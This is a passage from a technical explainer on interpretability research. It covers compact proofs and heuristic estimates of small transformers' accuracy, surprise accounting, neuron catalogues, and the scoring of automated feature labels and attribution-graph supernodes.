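The tests in earlier sections run a network on a sample of prompts, so they can miss a gap that matters only on other prompts. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input. The simplest such proof consists of a record of every addition and multiplication the network performs on each input, which establishes every output and therefore how accurate the network is. This proof is complete and needs no interpretability research, but a person who read it would learn almost nothing about how the network finds its answers.

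In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) therefore look at a proof's length as well as its result. Researchers who understand a network should be able to prove something about its accuracy in far fewer steps than a full trace takes. Anything they don't understand will make the proof longer or its conclusion weaker.

### Assuming the worst about unexplained parts

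Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation, applied to the weights of any model of a given design, never returns a number above that model's true accuracy. The second is the calculation itself, which the researchers run on their own model. If it returns 0.95, they have proved that the model is right on at least 95 per cent of inputs. They measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. The resulting bound is *tight* if it is close to the true accuracy and *vacuous* if it is close to zero, since no model's accuracy can be below zero.

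Gross and colleagues have to assume the worst about the parts they can't explain. They replace each part's output with whichever value does the most damage, a method they call *pessimal ablation*.

Suppose that on every input, the understood part of a model gives the right answer a lead of 3 over every other answer, and the unexplained part can shift this lead by at most 1. The lead is then at least 2, so the model is always right, and we can prove this without knowing what else the unexplained part does. If the unexplained part can shift the lead by up to 4, the lead might fall to −1. The proof then has to count every input as a possible error, so it establishes only that the accuracy is at least zero. The model may still always be right, because the unexplained part may never actually lower the lead by 3 or more.

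With a limit of 4, a proof can still certify some inputs. If the understood part gives a lead of 6 on a tenth of inputs and 3 on the rest, the proof certifies that tenth, and the bound is 10 per cent.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers. They trained each one from a different random starting point to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has a single attention head, no MLP layer and 8,320 parameters. On average, the models answer correctly for 99.92 per cent of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

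The short explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Increasing a number by one adds about 1.236 to its attention score, so 41 gets e^1.236 ≈ 3.4 times as much attention as 40. The order of the numbers has little effect, since the average accuracy hardly changed when the researchers zeroed the part of the attention scores that depends on position.

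They wrote 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this explanation. The *cubic* proof, whose computation grows with the cube of the number of possible values, uses relatively little of the explanation. It relies on a theorem about simplified sequences, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. To certify the sequence (17, 5, 40, 9), the researchers check sequences such as (17, 17, 40, 9) and (5, 5, 40, 9). If the model is right on all the simplified sequences, it is also right on the original, roughly because a mixture of distracting numbers can't do more harm than the worst of them alone. The researchers also assume the worst possible order of the numbers, which loses little because order hardly affects these models.

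The *sub-cubic* proofs save more steps. For example, they group all numbers well below the largest and assume that each has the worst effect of any in the group. Some also approximate the table of attention scores with a simpler one, in which the score depends almost entirely on the size of the number, and bound the remainder.

*Unexplained dimensions* are the free numbers someone would still have to look up to fully describe the model's behaviour, if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure are right.

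| Proof strategy | Proved accuracy | Operations (approx.) | Unexplained dimensions (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace of every input | 99.9% | 141 trillion | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, without shifting averages | 34.9% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention scores | 67.5% | 4 million | 4,000 |

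The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the full trace, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The advantage grows with sequence length. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, a full trace would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times as many as it took to train OpenAI's 2020 large language model GPT-3. The cubic proof establishes an average accuracy of at least 88.4 per cent for these models in under two minutes.

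The last column shows how much these short proofs leave unexplained. The cubic proof has 16,000 free numbers, more than the model's 8,320 parameters, so it saves steps but doesn't describe the model more briefly than the weights do. Even the 4,000 in the last row is about the size of the 64 × 64 table that lists how attending to each number changes each logit. Gross and colleagues found no way to check this table with less computation than calculating all of it. They know that the head copies numbers but not how its weights do so efficiently, which is a gap of the "role with no known computation" kind.

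When comparing proofs of the same type, a tighter bound is some evidence that the explanation is more accurate. Among proofs that simplify the attention scores, the bounds tended to be tighter for models where the simplification was more accurate. Across different types of proof, however, those that use more understanding of the model usually have weaker bounds. That understanding lets them skip steps, but every simplification leaves out something the model does.

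### Why small errors compound

The method in the fourth row of the table takes the same general approach as the one in the third but proves only half as much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one part of a model adds k to the right answer's lead and another subtracts k, where k depends on the last number in the sequence and ranges from 0 to 10. The two effects always cancel. But researchers who look for the worst case of each part separately will assume k = 0 for the first and k = 10 for the second, a total of −10. This can't happen on any input, because k is always the same for both parts. Gross and colleagues reduce such losses by moving the average effect of one part into the other before they look for worst cases. This requires knowing which effects vary together.

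Often nobody knows how errors combine. The attention scores in these models come from multiplying several matrices. If the researchers simplify the finished table of scores, the error is small. If they save more steps by simplifying each matrix separately, they must assume that the errors combine in the worst way. That worst-case error is orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the bound becomes vacuous.

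Depth makes this worse. If researchers know only that each layer can at most double an error, an error of 0.1 could grow to 0.1 × 2^10 ≈ 102 after ten layers. Most of the error might cancel out in a real network, but a proof has to show that it must. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short argument for this exists, because the errors have no structure that anyone could describe. If so, some proofs will stay long or weak however well researchers understand the rest of the network.

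### Opening the MLP in modular addition

In one well-studied case, modular addition, researchers did find the missing structure. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. With 59 "hours", 40 + 30 gives 11. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), earlier researchers had explained most of a small transformer that does this, but had treated its MLP layer as a black box. The MLP's role in that original model was to multiply trigonometric functions of the two inputs. Yip and colleagues studied a later variant that always gives the two numbers equal attention, where the MLP's role is to double an angle.

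The algorithm adds a and b with the help of circles. Let k be 2π/59 times some whole number.

1. The model represents a as the point (cos ka, sin ka) and b as (cos kb, sin kb).
2. The attention layer averages the two points. By a standard identity, (cos ka + cos kb)/2 = cos(k(a − b)/2) × cos(k(a + b)/2), and the same holds for the sines. The average therefore contains the angle k(a + b)/2, half of what the model needs.
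3. The MLP doubles this angle to k(a + b).
4. The last weights score each possible answer c by cos(k(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer.

The model in the main analysis does this for four values of k at once and adds the scores. Earlier researchers had confirmed step 3 only by running the MLP on every pair of inputs. This showed what the MLP does but not how, and would be impractical for a task with many more inputs.

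Yip and colleagues found that each neuron works mainly with one value of k and has its own offset, an angle φᵢ. Write s for k(a + b)/2 and t for kc. Apart from a factor that all these neurons share, neuron i adds

wᵢ × ReLU[cos(s + φᵢ)] × cos(t + 2φᵢ)

to the score of c. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and wᵢ is the neuron's weight. The weights have two regularities. The offset on the output side is almost exactly twice the offset on the input side, and the offsets are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

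The sum over neurons is therefore much like the sum of thin rectangles that students use to approximate the area under a curve. Each neuron supplies one rectangle with width wᵢ. With more and more neurons, the sum would approach

∫ ReLU[cos(s + φ)] cos(t + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(2s − t) = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π. To see why, put θ = s + φ. The second factor becomes cos(2θ − (2s − t)), which equals cos(2s − t) cos 2θ + sin(2s − t) sin 2θ. The sine term cancels over the circle, and ReLU removes the half of the circle where cos θ is negative. That leaves cos(2s − t) multiplied by the integral of cos θ cos 2θ from −π/2 to π/2, which is 2/3. The MLP doubles the angle by *numerical integration*.

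This explanation makes a short error bound possible. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the x/2 part integrates to zero, so Yip and colleagues bounded the error of the |x|/2 part. The curve in that integral has a slope of at most 2, so at a distance of 0.03 from a neuron's offset, it can differ from the height of the neuron's rectangle by at most 0.06. Adding up these limits, plus a small allowance for output offsets that aren't exactly double, gives a bound that holds for every a, b and c. Computing the bound doesn't require running the MLP on each pair of inputs, and the number of steps grows only with the number of neurons and the number of possible answers.

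For the four values of k, the proved bound on the error is 48 to 70 per cent of the integral's average size. This is informative, because a bound of 100 per cent would be no better than assuming that this part of the MLP outputs zero. But the bound is loose, since the measured error is only 3 to 5 per cent. Where rectangles are dense in one place and sparse in the next, the errors partly cancel, but the researchers know of no efficient way to include this in the proof.

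By explaining the MLP, Yip and colleagues also found a second mechanism. The factor shared by the neurons, |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, should make the logits small for some pairs of inputs. But a formula without this factor fitted the model's logits better than one with it (R² of 0.98 against 0.86). They traced the difference to a weaker second frequency in each neuron, usually twice the main one, which adds a term proportional to −cos(k(a − b)) × cos(k(a + b − c)). When the shared factor is zero and the main mechanism fails, cos(k(a − b)) is −1, so the extra term supports the right answer.

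Of 151 models trained from different random seeds, 100 had matching main frequencies on the input and output sides of all their neurons. In those 100 models, the measured integration error was below 0.1 in 82 per cent of cases, counting each value of k as a separate case. The proof covers only the MLP's integration step, and Yip and colleagues leave a bound on the whole model's logits to future work.

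### Heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the work of Gross and colleagues but considers proofs about large networks an unworkable long-term goal. Jacob Hilton explained why in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (June 2024). A proof has to account for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with the behaviour. Proving that such interactions have no structure is often very hard. For instance, mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, but nobody has proved it.

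ARC therefore proposes *heuristic explanations*, which give a best guess on the assumption that there is no structure beyond what somebody has pointed out. The guess changes when somebody finds more structure. ARC illustrates this with the sum of 20 digits from a decimal expansion. With no other information, each digit counts as 4.5, so the estimate is 90. If a calculation shows that the first digit is 5, the estimate rises to 90.5. The estimate becomes exact once all the digits are known.

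In the earlier example with a lead of 3, suppose that the unexplained part consists of four parts, each of which shifts the lead up or down by exactly 1. The worst case is a total shift of −4, which outweighs the lead, so a proof can't guarantee any accuracy. If we instead treat the four shifts as independent coin flips, as a heuristic explanation does, all four go against the right answer only once in 16 times, and the estimated accuracy is 15/16, or about 94 per cent. If somebody then discovers that all four parts respond to the same signal and always shift together, the estimate drops to 50 per cent, while the proof's bound remains true.

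Circuit researchers already reason this way informally. When they describe how one curve-detecting neuron drives a later one, they assume no other neuron cancels the connection unless they have found one that does, whereas a proof would have to rule out cancellation.

ARC also tested the idea on the models that find the largest of several numbers. A draft by Gabriel Wu roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them. Its estimates are much closer to the models' true accuracy than the proved bounds are.

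### Surprise accounting

Heuristic explanations need a measure of quality too, because anyone can make a guess. ARC's *surprise accounting* measures how surprising a behaviour remains once somebody has explained it. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a coin landing heads is worth 1 bit. The formula is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

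The first term counts the facts in the explanation that could easily have been otherwise. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given those facts. The two terms correspond to a proof's length and its tightness, but researchers can add them because both are in bits.

Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The top and bottom halves receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit outputs "true" for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, we would treat each output as a coin flip, which carries one bit of surprise, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

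A simple explanation is that the final gate is an OR. Stating this takes 1 bit because the gate could equally have been an AND. An OR gate gives "true" for three quarters of random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106.25 bits.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Across 15 pairs of corresponding places in the two halves, exactly one place in each first-layer pair has a NOT gate, while in later layers either both places have one or neither does. Stating this takes 15 bits. The pattern makes the two halves slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the probability of "true" to 0.78125, but the total hardly changes.

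The pattern becomes useful when combined with a second one: wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs of gates, which add 7 bits to the count. Together, the two patterns make the bottom half the exact negation of the top half, so one half is always true and the final OR always outputs "true".

| Explanation | Cost (bits) | Remaining surprise (bits) | Total (bits) |
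|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Plus the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Plus the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The second term measures the gap. The second explanation leaves about 91 bits of the circuit's behaviour unexplained, and the third leaves none. Hilton doesn't expect any explanation to do better than 23 bits, because he chose the top half at random and made the bottom half by negating it, which leaves no further pattern to find.

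The method also allows for behaviour that has no deeper explanation. If a network has memorised a list of unrelated facts, a lookup table may have the lowest total surprise of any explanation, and ARC would accept the table as good enough.

The number of bits depends on what researchers expect in advance. The OR gate takes 1 bit to specify only if AND and OR are equally likely beforehand. If nine gates in ten were ORs, specifying this one would take only 0.15 bits. For a trained network, the alternatives are much less obvious, and researchers have no agreed way to choose them.

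### Models with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

In 2026, ARC published *AlgZoo*, a set of small networks for testing how far this kind of explanation reaches. The models have 8 to 1,408 parameters and do simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC counts a *mechanistic estimate* of a model's accuracy as an explanation. Researchers derive this estimate from the model's structure, not from its results on sample inputs. They understand the model fully if the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select its weights.

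The smallest model that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁. It has to identify the smaller one, and it gets about one input in 13,000 wrong. Its answer depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that take different values in six regions of the plane. The answer is right whenever this expression has the same sign as x₀ − x₁. In four regions, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to show that the signs match. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ must be almost equal, and they agree to within about one part in 2¹¹. This implies an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹ ≈ 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

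The explanation costs about 40 bits:

- 10 bits for the signs of the parameters
- 4 bits for whether each of four parameters is larger or smaller than 1 in size
- 4 bits for which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in the first four regions
- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each

Almost no surprise remains. Training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal in those two regions, so ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the model, and considers the model fully understood.

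The next model has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5 per cent accurate. Checking every region would be too crude here, so the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. They believe they more or less understand this model, though they are less certain.

The researchers could only partly explain the model with 432 parameters, which reads ten numbers and is 95.3 per cent accurate. They worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 neurons compute. One, for example, holds the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent, and others hold the largest number with a different one left out. They used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99 per cent accurate, but it has 22 neurons, and they couldn't match most of the trained model's neurons to it. Most of the other 11 neurons have too many connections to separate easily. The researchers also had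 no way to handle the errors in their approximations, which grow as they consider more complex neurons.

ARC has set other researchers the easier challenge of estimating this model's accuracy from its structure as precisely as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat because running the model on 10,000 random inputs gives its accuracy with a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. For most of the larger models in the collection, ARC would consider a mechanistic estimate that matched sampling a major research breakthrough.

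### Guarantees and estimates

Gross and colleagues could prove something useful about models with 8,320 parameters, while ARC couldn't explain one with 432, partly because the two standards differ. A proof can rely on looking up thousands of numbers that nobody understands and still give a good bound, as the cubic proof does. Surprise accounting would count each of those numbers against the explanation. The tasks also differ, since choosing the largest number with one attention head is a simpler computation than updating 16 interconnected neurons ten times.

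The largest whole model whose accuracy these studies bounded had about 13,000 parameters and was trained to find the largest of ten numbers between 0 and 127. The bound for modular addition covers only one step of the computation in a larger component, an MLP layer with about 131,000 weights. Heuristic estimates came close to the true accuracy for the models that find the largest number. The largest success by ARC's stricter standard of full understanding was the model with 32 parameters, and even that was uncertain. All these models are tiny compared with GPT-2 small, which has more than 100 million parameters.

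A bound remains true whatever anyone discovers later. Gross and colleagues also point out that their proofs divide the inputs into groups and bound the performance on each, so the results can be adapted to a different mix of inputs, including one chosen by an adversary. An average-case estimate lacks these advantages. If a network contains a hidden mechanism that rarely acts, an explanation that omits it may give an almost perfect estimate of overall accuracy and still be wrong about the inputs that trigger the mechanism.

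A bound also needs an exact definition of correct behaviour, which is easier to write for "output the largest number" than for "give an honest answer". Heuristic estimates have the same problem. For large networks, the more immediate obstacle to proofs is compounding error, which can make a bound too loose to guarantee anything. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might have to relax worst-case assumptions in favour of heuristic ones.

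## Written descriptions of parts, and how they are scored

Proofs and bit counts have so far worked only on small models. Researchers describe larger networks mostly in words, such as "name mover" for an attention head or "say a capital" for a group of features. Because a wrong label doesn't show up as a gap, they need ways to test the labels and a way to mark the parts that have none.

### A catalogue with leftovers

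In 2020, Chris Olah and collaborators at OpenAI published a catalogue of the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of the image classifier InceptionV1. They sorted the neurons by hand into families, such as a dozen neurons that detect the same pattern in different orientations. They decided what each neuron detects by looking at photographs that activate it, artificial images optimised to activate it, and its weights to neighbouring layers.

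In the first layer, 85 per cent of the neurons detect either lines or contrasting colours, according to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter item about the catalogue. By the fifth layer there are over a dozen families, and many neurons still don't fit any of them. Some seem to be a step towards detecting an animal's body parts, but they respond to so many other things that they have no simple name. The catalogue leaves such neurons outside its named families, so a reader can see that they lack a description.

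It is harder to tell how well anyone understands the neurons that have names. Olah and his collaborators suspected that some families of neurons were real but regarded many others as convenient groupings. They studied some neurons in enough detail to fill an article and others for only a few minutes. Leaving a neuron unnamed can be better than forcing a label on it. An existing automated method, which gave each neuron the concept it correlated with best, labelled one neuron a cat detector, although that neuron seems to detect whiskers that point left.

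Sometimes a neuron has no name because it is the wrong unit to describe. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the same five layers. One second-layer neuron that the catalogue could not categorise split into several features, so no single label would have fitted it. These features respond to brightness gradients in different directions, to colour contrast and to complex edge patterns.

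A family can also look complete when it isn't. *Curve Detectors*, an earlier study of these neurons, reported that the network's curve detectors "collectively span all orientations". But Gorton found features for curves in several orientations that none of the neurons responded to. The catalogue could not have marked these features as unknown, because no single neuron corresponded to them.

Learned features don't determine how many parts there are, either. One neuron responds to curves in two very different orientations. It split mainly into one feature for each orientation, plus a third that still responded to both. When Gorton trained autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active features, the third feature weakened and the other two strengthened, so the third may have been an artefact of the training settings. Gorton presents all these results as examples from an early study and does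 not claim to know how common such cases are.

### Rebuilding a circuit from its description

A demanding test of a written description is to build a network from it. To make the hand-built copy of InceptionV1's curve detectors mentioned earlier, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, worked from a description that goes roughly as follows:

1. Neurons in the earliest layers detect short edges.
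2. Later neurons combine edges into lines and small curves.
3. Each curve detector combines lines and small curves. It has positive weights from the shapes that lie along the curve it detects.

InceptionV1's ten curve detectors are approximately rotated copies of one another, so anyone who understands one largely understands the rest. The researchers used this understanding to set about 50,000 weights in a new network by hand, without copying them from InceptionV1. They then showed both networks drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations, and the new network's neurons responded approximately as InceptionV1's did.

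"Detects curves" is too vague to build anything from, so a description has to specify the computation before anyone can test it by building an artificial network. But the comparison with the original network covers only the behaviour that the builders chose to measure. The artificial network handles changes in colour and texture less well than the original, so the description omits whatever makes the original more robust. Testing with drawn curves alone could not have exposed this gap. The method also depends heavily on the rotated copies, which greatly reduce how much someone has to understand. It is unclear whether language models have a similar regularity.

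### Predicting activations from a label

Nobody can rebuild millions of features by hand, so researchers usually test labels by how well they predict activations. Bills and colleagues introduced this approach, known as *explainer–simulator* scoring, in 2023. It uses two language models:

1. The explainer reads passages in which the tokens that activate a feature are marked, and writes a label.
2. The simulator reads the label and the unmarked passages, and predicts the feature's activation on each token.
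3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Suppose the explainer labels a feature "cities", and the two models are then tested on a five-token sentence (the numbers are invented):

| | Ben | moved | to | Cairo | yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Both rows have an average of 2. To get the correlation, subtract 2 from every number, multiply the two results for each token, and add up the products. This gives 60. Then divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, which are 46 and 80:

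r = 60 / √(46 × 80) ≈ 0.99

A perfect prediction would score 1, so "cities" scores well, but "African capitals" would have led to the same predictions and therefore the same score. Suppose the next sentence is "Ana moved to Rome yesterday", and the activations are 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Given the label "cities", the simulator also predicts 10 for Rome, so the label's score over all ten tokens falls to 0.60, while "African capitals" scores 0.98. We can use the score to reject a label only if the test passages include a case where the label is wrong.

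Even the better label doesn't predict the activation of 1 on "moved" and "to". This hardly affects the correlation, which depends mostly on the peak at "Cairo". But if a later part of the network responds to these small activations, the label omits something important. And because the score measures only what activates the feature, the label may not describe how the feature affects the model's output.

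High scores don't require a trained model. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) cites an experiment by Heap and colleagues in which sparse autoencoder features could get similar scores in trained transformers and in ones with random weights. A good score therefore shows that somebody can predict when a feature is active, which is possible even if the model computes nothing useful with it.

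### When every input fits on one plot

Labels based on text examples can go wrong because the examples are a small sample of what the model might read. Ameisen and colleagues removed this problem when they studied how a model adds two numbers below 100. There are only 100 × 100 = 10,000 such sums, so they could plot a feature's activation on every one. The plots showed that some of their labels based on text examples were wrong, and they corrected those labels.

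Suppose a feature's strongest examples include "36 + 59", "16 + 29" and "46 + 9". "The sum ends in 5" is a reasonable label, but in all three examples the first number also ends in 6 and the second in 9, and the feature might respond only to that combination. On a grid with the first number on one axis and the second on the other, a feature for sums that end in 5 is active at 1,000 points, which form diagonal lines, while a feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 is active at 100 separate points. The two features also belong at different steps of the computation, since the first represents the result and the second represents the inputs.

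Automated labels have similar trouble with arithmetic. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, labelled each feature using five text examples and the tokens it most promotes and suppresses. On arithmetic prompts, the labels for groups of features were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier work had found.

Researchers can't list every input for most behaviours, but they can choose new prompts that separate the likely explanations. Birardi and Paulo give an example from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. On the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one feature was active on "is", which suggests that it detects that word. On other prompts it was active on "is", "as" and "the", and most strongly on a "the" that came just before "capital". The feature seems to promote "capital" as the next word, so labelling it an "is" detector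 would have misdescribed its role.

### What a supernode leaves out

Researchers simplify a pruned attribution graph by grouping its features into supernodes. For the Dallas prompt, features that respond to "Texas" in different contexts might become a supernode called "Texas". Annotating a whole graph by hand this way can take one or two hours.

A supernode hides differences between its members. Suppose that three features in the "Texas" group change the logit of "Austin" by +4, +3 and −5. Two features strongly support the answer and one strongly opposes it, but a diagram that shows only the total of +2 makes the whole group look weakly supportive. The opposing feature may be the most important part of the group for explaining why the model sometimes gets this question wrong.

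The boundaries of a supernode also depend on the prompt. For the Dallas prompt, Patel and colleagues let features for neighbouring Southern states form one group, separate from Texas. This is sensible for explaining how the model reaches "Austin", but the same group would hide the relevant distinctions in a question about Louisiana.

Grouping doesn't usually cover the whole graph. One published human annotation of the Dallas graph for Gemma-2-2B puts 21 features into five supernodes. If only grouped features count as explained, its completeness score is 0.70 and its replacement score is 0.30. A replacement score of 0.30 means that 70 per cent of the influence from the prompt to the answer passes through something outside the five supernodes.

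### Three automated labelling systems

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates both the grouping and the labelling. It starts from a graph of MLP neurons, which the same researchers had argued can be as sparse as a graph of learned features. For each neuron on each prompt, it calculates an *attribution profile*, which lists estimates of how much each earlier token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token.

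These profiles can include effects that a label based on nearby text would miss. Arora and colleagues sampled 128 neurons from every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The preceding eight tokens accounted well for what activated the neurons only in the first three layers. Many neurons in the early layers also mainly affected predictions at later positions in the text.

To decide which neurons belong together, ADAG compares their profiles. It calculates one similarity for the inputs and one for the outputs, sets negative values to zero, and takes the harmonic mean of the two. If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1, the result is

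2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18

whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. If their effects on the output are opposed, the result is zero. This makes it unlikely that the +4 and −5 features above end up in the same group. On questions about state capitals, with 16 groups, only 0.1 per cent of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output. With a standard clustering method, the figure was 14.4 per cent.

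The groups are still not sharply separated. On a scale where 1 means compact, distinct groups and 0 means a typical member lies on the border between two, ADAG's grouping scored 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. The researchers also choose the number of groups themselves. The boxes in the final diagram may therefore make the groups look more distinct than they are.

ADAG then writes several candidate labels for each group's inputs and outputs, scores them with a simulator, and keeps the best. Arora and colleagues compared these labels with human labels on eight groups from the capitals task. For inputs, the average correlation was 0.77 for ADAG's labels and 0.78 for the human ones. For outputs, it was 0.81 for ADAG's labels and 0.65 for the human ones. ADAG has an advantage in this comparison because it selects its labels by the same score, but the results show that automated labels can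 predict a group's behaviour about as well as human ones. They sometimes do worse, as on the inputs of a group that promotes "Austin", where ADAG's label scored 0.44 and the human label 0.67.

ADAG has no category for "unknown". The clustering must put every neuron in the graph into a group, and every group gets its best-scoring label even if that score is poor. Readers have to look at the scores as well as the labels to find the gaps. Neurons with small effects are missing because ADAG removes them before it groups the rest.

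Patel and colleagues' system is simpler. A language model, GPT-5 mini, writes a label for each feature, then reads the labels in batches and sorts the features into supernodes. It may leave a feature ungrouped. This costs about five cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features.

The researchers tested the system on 100 questions that require an intermediate step, such as going from Dallas to Texas before naming the capital. Half the questions went through a US state and half through a country. The system produced a supernode for the right state or country in 97 cases. In one of the other three, the pruned graph contained no feature for the state or country. In the other two, the graph contained a suitable feature, but the system left it ungrouped.

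GPT-5 mini is given the question as well as the features, so it could have derived a group for Texas from the question alone. Interventions provide better evidence. The probability of the right answer fell when Patel and colleagues switched off the supernodes for the intermediate step, and rose when they doubled the supernodes' strength. This shows that the supernodes affect the answer, but not that they contain everything the model uses for the step.

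"Ungrouped" is the closest this system comes to "unknown", but the instructions also tell GPT-5 mini to leave out features that seem irrelevant, such as those for punctuation. Ungrouped features can therefore include both these and features the model doesn't understand. The two missed features in the capitals test show that ungrouped features can be essential.

On 15 graphs that people had annotated, Patel and colleagues gave a language model the description of a supernode and asked it to pick the supernode's one member out of ten features. The model succeeded 66.6 per cent of the time for human supernodes and 80.8 per cent for automated ones of similar size. When the automated system sorted every feature in the graph, the figure rose to 93.4 per cent. But the nine wrong options were ungrouped features from the same graph. As the system groups more of the meaningful features, those left over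 may become easier to rule out, which would raise the score even if the descriptions were no better. In a second test, the model had to recognise passages that activate the supernode, and its scores for human and automated groups of similar size were almost the same.

Patel and colleagues present their labels as a source of hypotheses. They annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had another model select 10 for human review, and found two of those interesting. In one, Gemma-2-2B continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Many active features related to rivers, although the text had not mentioned water, and the model then wrote "of the Flathead River". The model may have been planning ahead to the river's name, but confirming that would require a separate test.

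*Probe prompting*, the method of Birardi and Paulo, groups features by fixed rules. A language model first writes four or five new prompts that resemble the original but involve different concepts. The system records where each feature is active on these prompts and assigns it one of four roles:

- It detects a particular word, such as "Texas".
- It detects a family of related words.
- It responds diffusely, without a clear peak, which the researchers interpret as representing a relationship or context.
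- It promotes a particular word as a later output.

Features with the same role and name then form a supernode. Numerical thresholds determine every assignment, so a researcher can check why a feature is in its group.

The graph for the Dallas prompt had 1,182 features. The method grouped 458 of them into eight supernodes for concepts such as "Texas" and "say Austin", and left the other 724 ungrouped. When only grouped features were counted as explained, the completeness score was 0.83 and the replacement score was 0.53, both higher than for the 21-feature human annotation.

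Birardi and Paulo tested the labels by using them to change the model's answers. If a group really represents Texas, then suppressing the groups for one state and amplifying the groups for another should change the capital that the model names. They tried this with every ordered pair of states and with three other kinds of question. For comparison, they changed equally many random features from the same layers, and also features chosen only for their large influence in the graph. These are the shares of pairs for which the model gave the intended new answer:

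| Question | Pairs | Labelled features | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labels contain information that size and influence do not. However, the researchers tried several combinations of groups and several strengths for each pair, and counted a success if any of them worked. The low rate for paintings also suggests that labels written under the same rules can be much less useful for another kind of question.

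A successful swap doesn't show that a group is complete. On swaps with Dallas as the target, the automated groups succeeded for 40 of 49 states and the much smaller human groups for 38. The 21 features in the human annotation were evidently enough to redirect the answer almost as often, though they covered much less of the graph's influence.

Probe prompting assigns every feature a role and never labels one "unknown". The role for diffuse responses could hide features that nobody understands, because these may also lack a clear peak. Features can be left out of the supernodes for the main concepts, but as in the system of Patel and colleagues, this doesn't show whether they are unimportant or unexplained.

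### Agreement with published explanations

Some systems also design their own experiments. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built a research agent to test how well such systems can be evaluated. They gave it the components of a known circuit and asked it to work out each component's role. The agent, which used Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Opus 4.1, could patch activations, inspect attention patterns, and convert intermediate vectors into scores for possible next words. In each round it read the latest results, proposed three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. On average, it made 14.2 tool calls per component over 4.5 rounds. Claude then grouped the components by their descriptions.

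The researchers compared the results with six published circuit analyses. Two covered the indirect-object task, in GPT-2 small and in a Pythia model, and the other four covered comparing years, forming acronyms, identifying an object's colour, and tracking which box an object is in. Another language model, GPT-5, acted as judge and matched each of the agent's explanations to one in the original study.

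The agent's explanations agreed fairly well with the published ones, though usually not perfectly. A simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its explanation in one pass, reached similar agreement. Choosing its own experiments therefore gave the agent no consistent advantage on this measure.

Haklay and colleagues argue that agreement of this kind is weak evidence, partly because the published account may be wrong or incomplete. An earlier study had labelled one attention head in the Pythia model a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. When the researchers checked the head on 150 ordinary passages, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. An agent that repeated the published label would have scored better than one that found the discrepancy.

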